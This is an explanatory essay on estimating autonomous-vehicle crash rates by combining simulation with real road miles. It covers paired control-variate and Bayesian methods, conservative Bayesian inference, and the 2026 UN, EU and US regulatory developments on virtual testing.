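Real driving can correct a simulated estimate even when a fleet has driven too little to measure its crash rate directly. Engineers can compare results from the same situations on the road and in the simulator to remove the simulator's bias. They can also treat the simulated rate as a provisional estimate and revise it as the fleet drives more miles.

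### Running the same drives on the road and in simulation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a paired method. Engineers record *n* real drives and measure an outcome *F* in each, such as how close the car came to another vehicle. They rebuild each drive in the simulator, run the same software through it and measure the same outcome, *G*. Then they simulate *k* more situations from the same mix of driving, with outcomes *G*′. Their estimate of the average real outcome is

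(1/*n*) Σ (*F* − β*G*) + (1/*k*) Σ β*G*′,

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Statisticians call *G* a control variate. If the *n* real drives happened to be easier than usual, the simulator also shows them as easier than the other *k*, and the formula corrects for it. If the simulator overstates every distance by two metres, the error appears in both sums and cancels.

With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

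(Var(*F*)/*n*) × (1 − ρ²*k*/(*n* + *k*)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With unlimited simulation the last factor becomes 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.36, so engineers need only 36% of the real miles they would need without the simulator.

Luo and colleagues tested combining simulated and real drives, using a simulator that rebuilds scenes from driving logs. They had 138 paired drives at intersections and 781 that were only simulated. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the 138 pairs gave the same precision as 807 real drives. Such a high correlation is plausible for this measure because the rebuilt scene already contains the recorded road and traffic.

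The gain almost disappeared in a test with a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07. A network trained on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. The reported benefit was equivalent to running 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by only 6%.

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, corrects a large set of predictions with a small set of true outcomes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. Their estimate is the simulated average plus a "rectifier", the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials. This is the formula above with β fixed at 1.

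Fixing β can make the estimate worse than one based on road data alone. The table shows the road miles needed with unlimited simulation as a fraction of the road miles needed without simulation, assuming real and simulated outcomes have the same variance.

| Correlation ρ | Best β | β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 180% |
| 0.43 | 82% | 114% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version with an adjustable weight and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. This requires the paired drives to be a random sample of the driving whose crash rate is being estimated, but Luo and colleagues point out that companies often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations.

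Control variates can also speed up simulation without any road data. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies them to the few variables that matter most in a test and adjusts them to the tested vehicle's results. The method helped most when that vehicle drove very differently from the stand-in used to design the test. It reduces sampling error but not error in the traffic model.

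### When the paired miles contain no crash

Every drive has a closest distance, but nearly every drive ends without a crash. If real and simulated crashes are equally common, their correlation is roughly the share of real crashes that recur when the simulator reruns the same drive. A correlation of 0.8 would require simulated crashes in about 80% of the drives that ended in a real crash. Crashes often depend on details such as when another driver glanced away, so a rerun may well end safely. If only 10% of the crashes recur, simulation reduces the road miles needed by about 1%.

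Even with a correlation of 0.8, a fleet would need 12 million paired miles and about 36 real crashes to measure the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles with a standard error of 10%.

Suppose the true rate is 3 crashes per million miles, the simulator's rate is 1, and engineers have 100,000 paired miles. About two times in three, the pairs will contain no crash on the road or in the simulator. If the engineers estimate β from the pairs, they find no correlation, set β to zero and report the road result of no crashes. If they fix β at 1, the rectifier is zero and they report the simulator's rate of 1. Either way, they have too few paired miles to check the rate they report.

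A standard error calculated from these pairs would also be misleading, because 100,000 miles without a disagreement would make it zero. By the rule of three, those miles rule out only a gap of more than about 30 crashes per million miles, ten times the human rate. Badithela and colleagues avoid false precision by using intervals that are valid for small samples and assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With no crashes, such an interval would be too wide to be useful.

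Letting a model choose which cases to check in the real world does not reliably solve this. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events, meaning its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

Paired drives are more useful for near misses, from which an analyst can then extrapolate to crashes, but the correlation may be modest there too. Luo and colleagues compared a simulation in which other road users followed fixed paths with a more compute-intensive one in which they reacted. The correlation between the two was about 0.43 for how often TTC fell below 1 second at intersections, so pairing them saves at most 18% of the compute-intensive runs. The study did not aim to estimate tail risks, which it lists as future work.

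### Using simulation as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown crash rate, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. A gamma distribution is a convenient prior because it acts like a record of *a* crashes in *b* miles. If crashes are independent, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, then after *x* crashes in *m* real miles the posterior is a gamma distribution that acts like a record of *a* + *x* crashes in *b* + *m* miles, and the new estimate of the crash rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *m*).

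Suppose a simulator estimates 1 crash per million miles, while the true rate is 3. The table shows how the estimate changes if the fleet then has exactly the number of crashes expected at the true rate. All rates are per million miles.

| Prior taken from simulation | After 10 million miles and 30 crashes | 95% interval | After 100 million miles and 300 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash in 1 million miles | 2.8 | 1.9 to 3.9 | 3.0 |
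| 10 crashes in 10 million miles | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 crashes in 100 million miles | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 |

An analyst can easily create the prior in the last row by mistake, by simulating until 100 crashes have occurred and using the resulting standard error of 10% as the prior's uncertainty. This treats simulated crashes as real ones and ignores model error. With this prior, the estimate would come within 10% of the truth only after about 570 million real miles, more than twice what Waymo's fleet had driven by mid-2026.

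The 95% interval in that row does not show that the simulator is wrong, but an analyst would see this from a simple comparison of the prior with the road data before combining them. If the true rate were 1 crash per million miles, the probability of 30 or more crashes in 10 million miles would be less than one in a million.

The analyst can also make the prior weaker from the start. A gamma prior with a relative standard deviation of *s* carries as much weight as 1/*s*² observed crashes, so results from a simulator that might be off by 50% count as 4 crashes, however many crashes it simulated. With a prior of 4 crashes in 4 million miles, the estimate after 10 million real miles is 2.4 crashes per million miles.

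Even without simulation, the choice of prior affects the crash rate estimated from the same road data. Betschinske and colleagues note that the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, puts more weight near zero than a flat prior does. If a fleet has no crashes, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is 3.0 divided by the miles driven under the flat prior, and 1.9 divided by the miles driven under the Jeffreys prior. To show a rate below Michigan's, the fleet would need 1 million crash-free miles under the flat prior and 640,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

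### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who has to state a full prior may add assumptions that go beyond what anyone knows, and that the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions when testing has produced few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its design target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

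For a fleet with no failures, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ, the assessor's stated confidence, exactly at the design target ε. The rest lies just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out, where a bad vehicle is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* failure-free miles, the odds that the rate is below *p* are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*).

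In Zhao and colleagues' example, *p* is the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the design target is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% (19 to 1), and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million. RAND's method, which uses no prior, requires 275 million, about the same as this method requires for an assessor who starts at even odds.

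The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles is therefore valid only if the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation or from checks of simple backup systems that can stop the car. Simulation can justify it only to the extent that the simulator includes the causes of fatal crashes. If the simulator gives the software perfect perception, a billion safe simulated miles provide no evidence that the software will detect a stopped lorry at night.

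After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to show that the rate is below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior.

Simulation can also help carry road evidence over to a new release. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to claim a fatality rate below that of human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new release is no worse, the new release needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new release needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old release needed. Simulating both releases in the same traffic could help justify that confidence.

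Assessors who try to be careful can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior chosen as the worst case for one measure, such as the chance of meeting a limit, can be too favourable for another, such as the expected failure rate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a similar problem with incomplete logs. They studied a monitor that can override the driving software, and that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log records four failures but not their kind, even a cautious reading can lead to a dangerously optimistic claim.

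Road data can depend on simulation too. When the monitor brakes and there is no crash, no one observes whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Salako and Muhammad note that assessors then have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, and that the result depends on the model they use.

### Reporting a range

A report on a simulated crash rate should give the sampling error and the model error separately, since only sampling error has a standard formula. For example, a baseline simulation might estimate 1.0 crash per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.06 that reflects only sampling error. To examine model error, analysts can change one uncertain assumption at a time and rerun the simulation.

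| Assumption changed | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often other cars cut in closely | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| How quickly other drivers react | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Crashes because the software misses an object | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the first two effects multiply and the missed objects add up to 1 crash per million miles, the combined range is 0.56 to 3.2 crashes per million miles. The sampling interval alone would suggest that the vehicle is three times as safe as Michigan's human drivers, but the combined range includes the possibility that it is slightly less safe. The range is not a 95% interval, because nobody knows how probable each assumption is, and the highest value requires all of them to be wrong in the same direction.

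Road miles can then narrow the range. If the fleet drives 10 million miles and has 10 crashes, the 95% interval from those crashes alone is 0.48 to 1.84 crashes per million miles, which rules out the upper part of the range. The largest spread in the table comes from reaction times and missed objects, so the analyst can study those assumptions next.

This calculation assumes a constant crash rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* cautions that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption, so a report should also state which software release and locations the rate applies to.

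### UN, EU and US rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approvals that participating countries recognise from one another. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. For Regulation No. 185, that date still depends on governments, because the draft, which the United Nations (2026) received on 28 July, counts as adopted six months after the official notice unless enough countries object.

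According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also monitor vehicles after launch and write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. An amendment proposed on 10 June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For crash estimates, they would have to disclose, for example, that a simulator does not model snow or perception errors.

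According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a draft guidance document from May, which explains how to assess a simulator's credibility but adds no obligations. It reports that officials were still discussing a revised version in September.

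They also have not agreed on how large a simulator's error may be. At a 7 May workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, participants listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to settle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their text on EUR-Lex includes criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". A UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026. It lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking but did not change the criteria for simulators. The new parking tests require the car to avoid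 every collision in its direction of travel in set scenarios, so they do not measure a crash rate.

The United States mostly collects evidence after vehicles are on the road. In March, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's crash reporting for automated vehicles, with changes. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation to inform the US position and any future domestic action. A paper that the agency submitted to the UN group on 9 October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies" as a potential chapter. The chapter is so far only a heading for further work, with no requirements yet for what a company's simulator must show.

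China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions, its representative told the UN working group in January.

### What developers publish

Developers have published their safety arguments, but outsiders can check little of the simulation behind them. In a 2026 study, Liu and colleagues compared published accounts from three developers. Waymo organises its case around hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Cruise covered areas such as crashworthiness and operational safety. Aurora based its process on international standards covering both malfunctions and hazards that arise when a system works as designed. Liu and colleagues found the disclosures limited and the details of the testing largely inaccessible. They propose that an independent body run the tests, without needing access to the software's internals.

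Companies publish the number of simulated miles more readily than any other figure. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on real roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. At 500 simulated miles for each real one, *k*/(*n* + *k*) in the control variate formula is 0.998, so simulating more miles would hardly improve the estimate. How much the simulated miles help depends almost entirely on ρ, which an outsider could calculate only from paired simulated and real results for the same drives.
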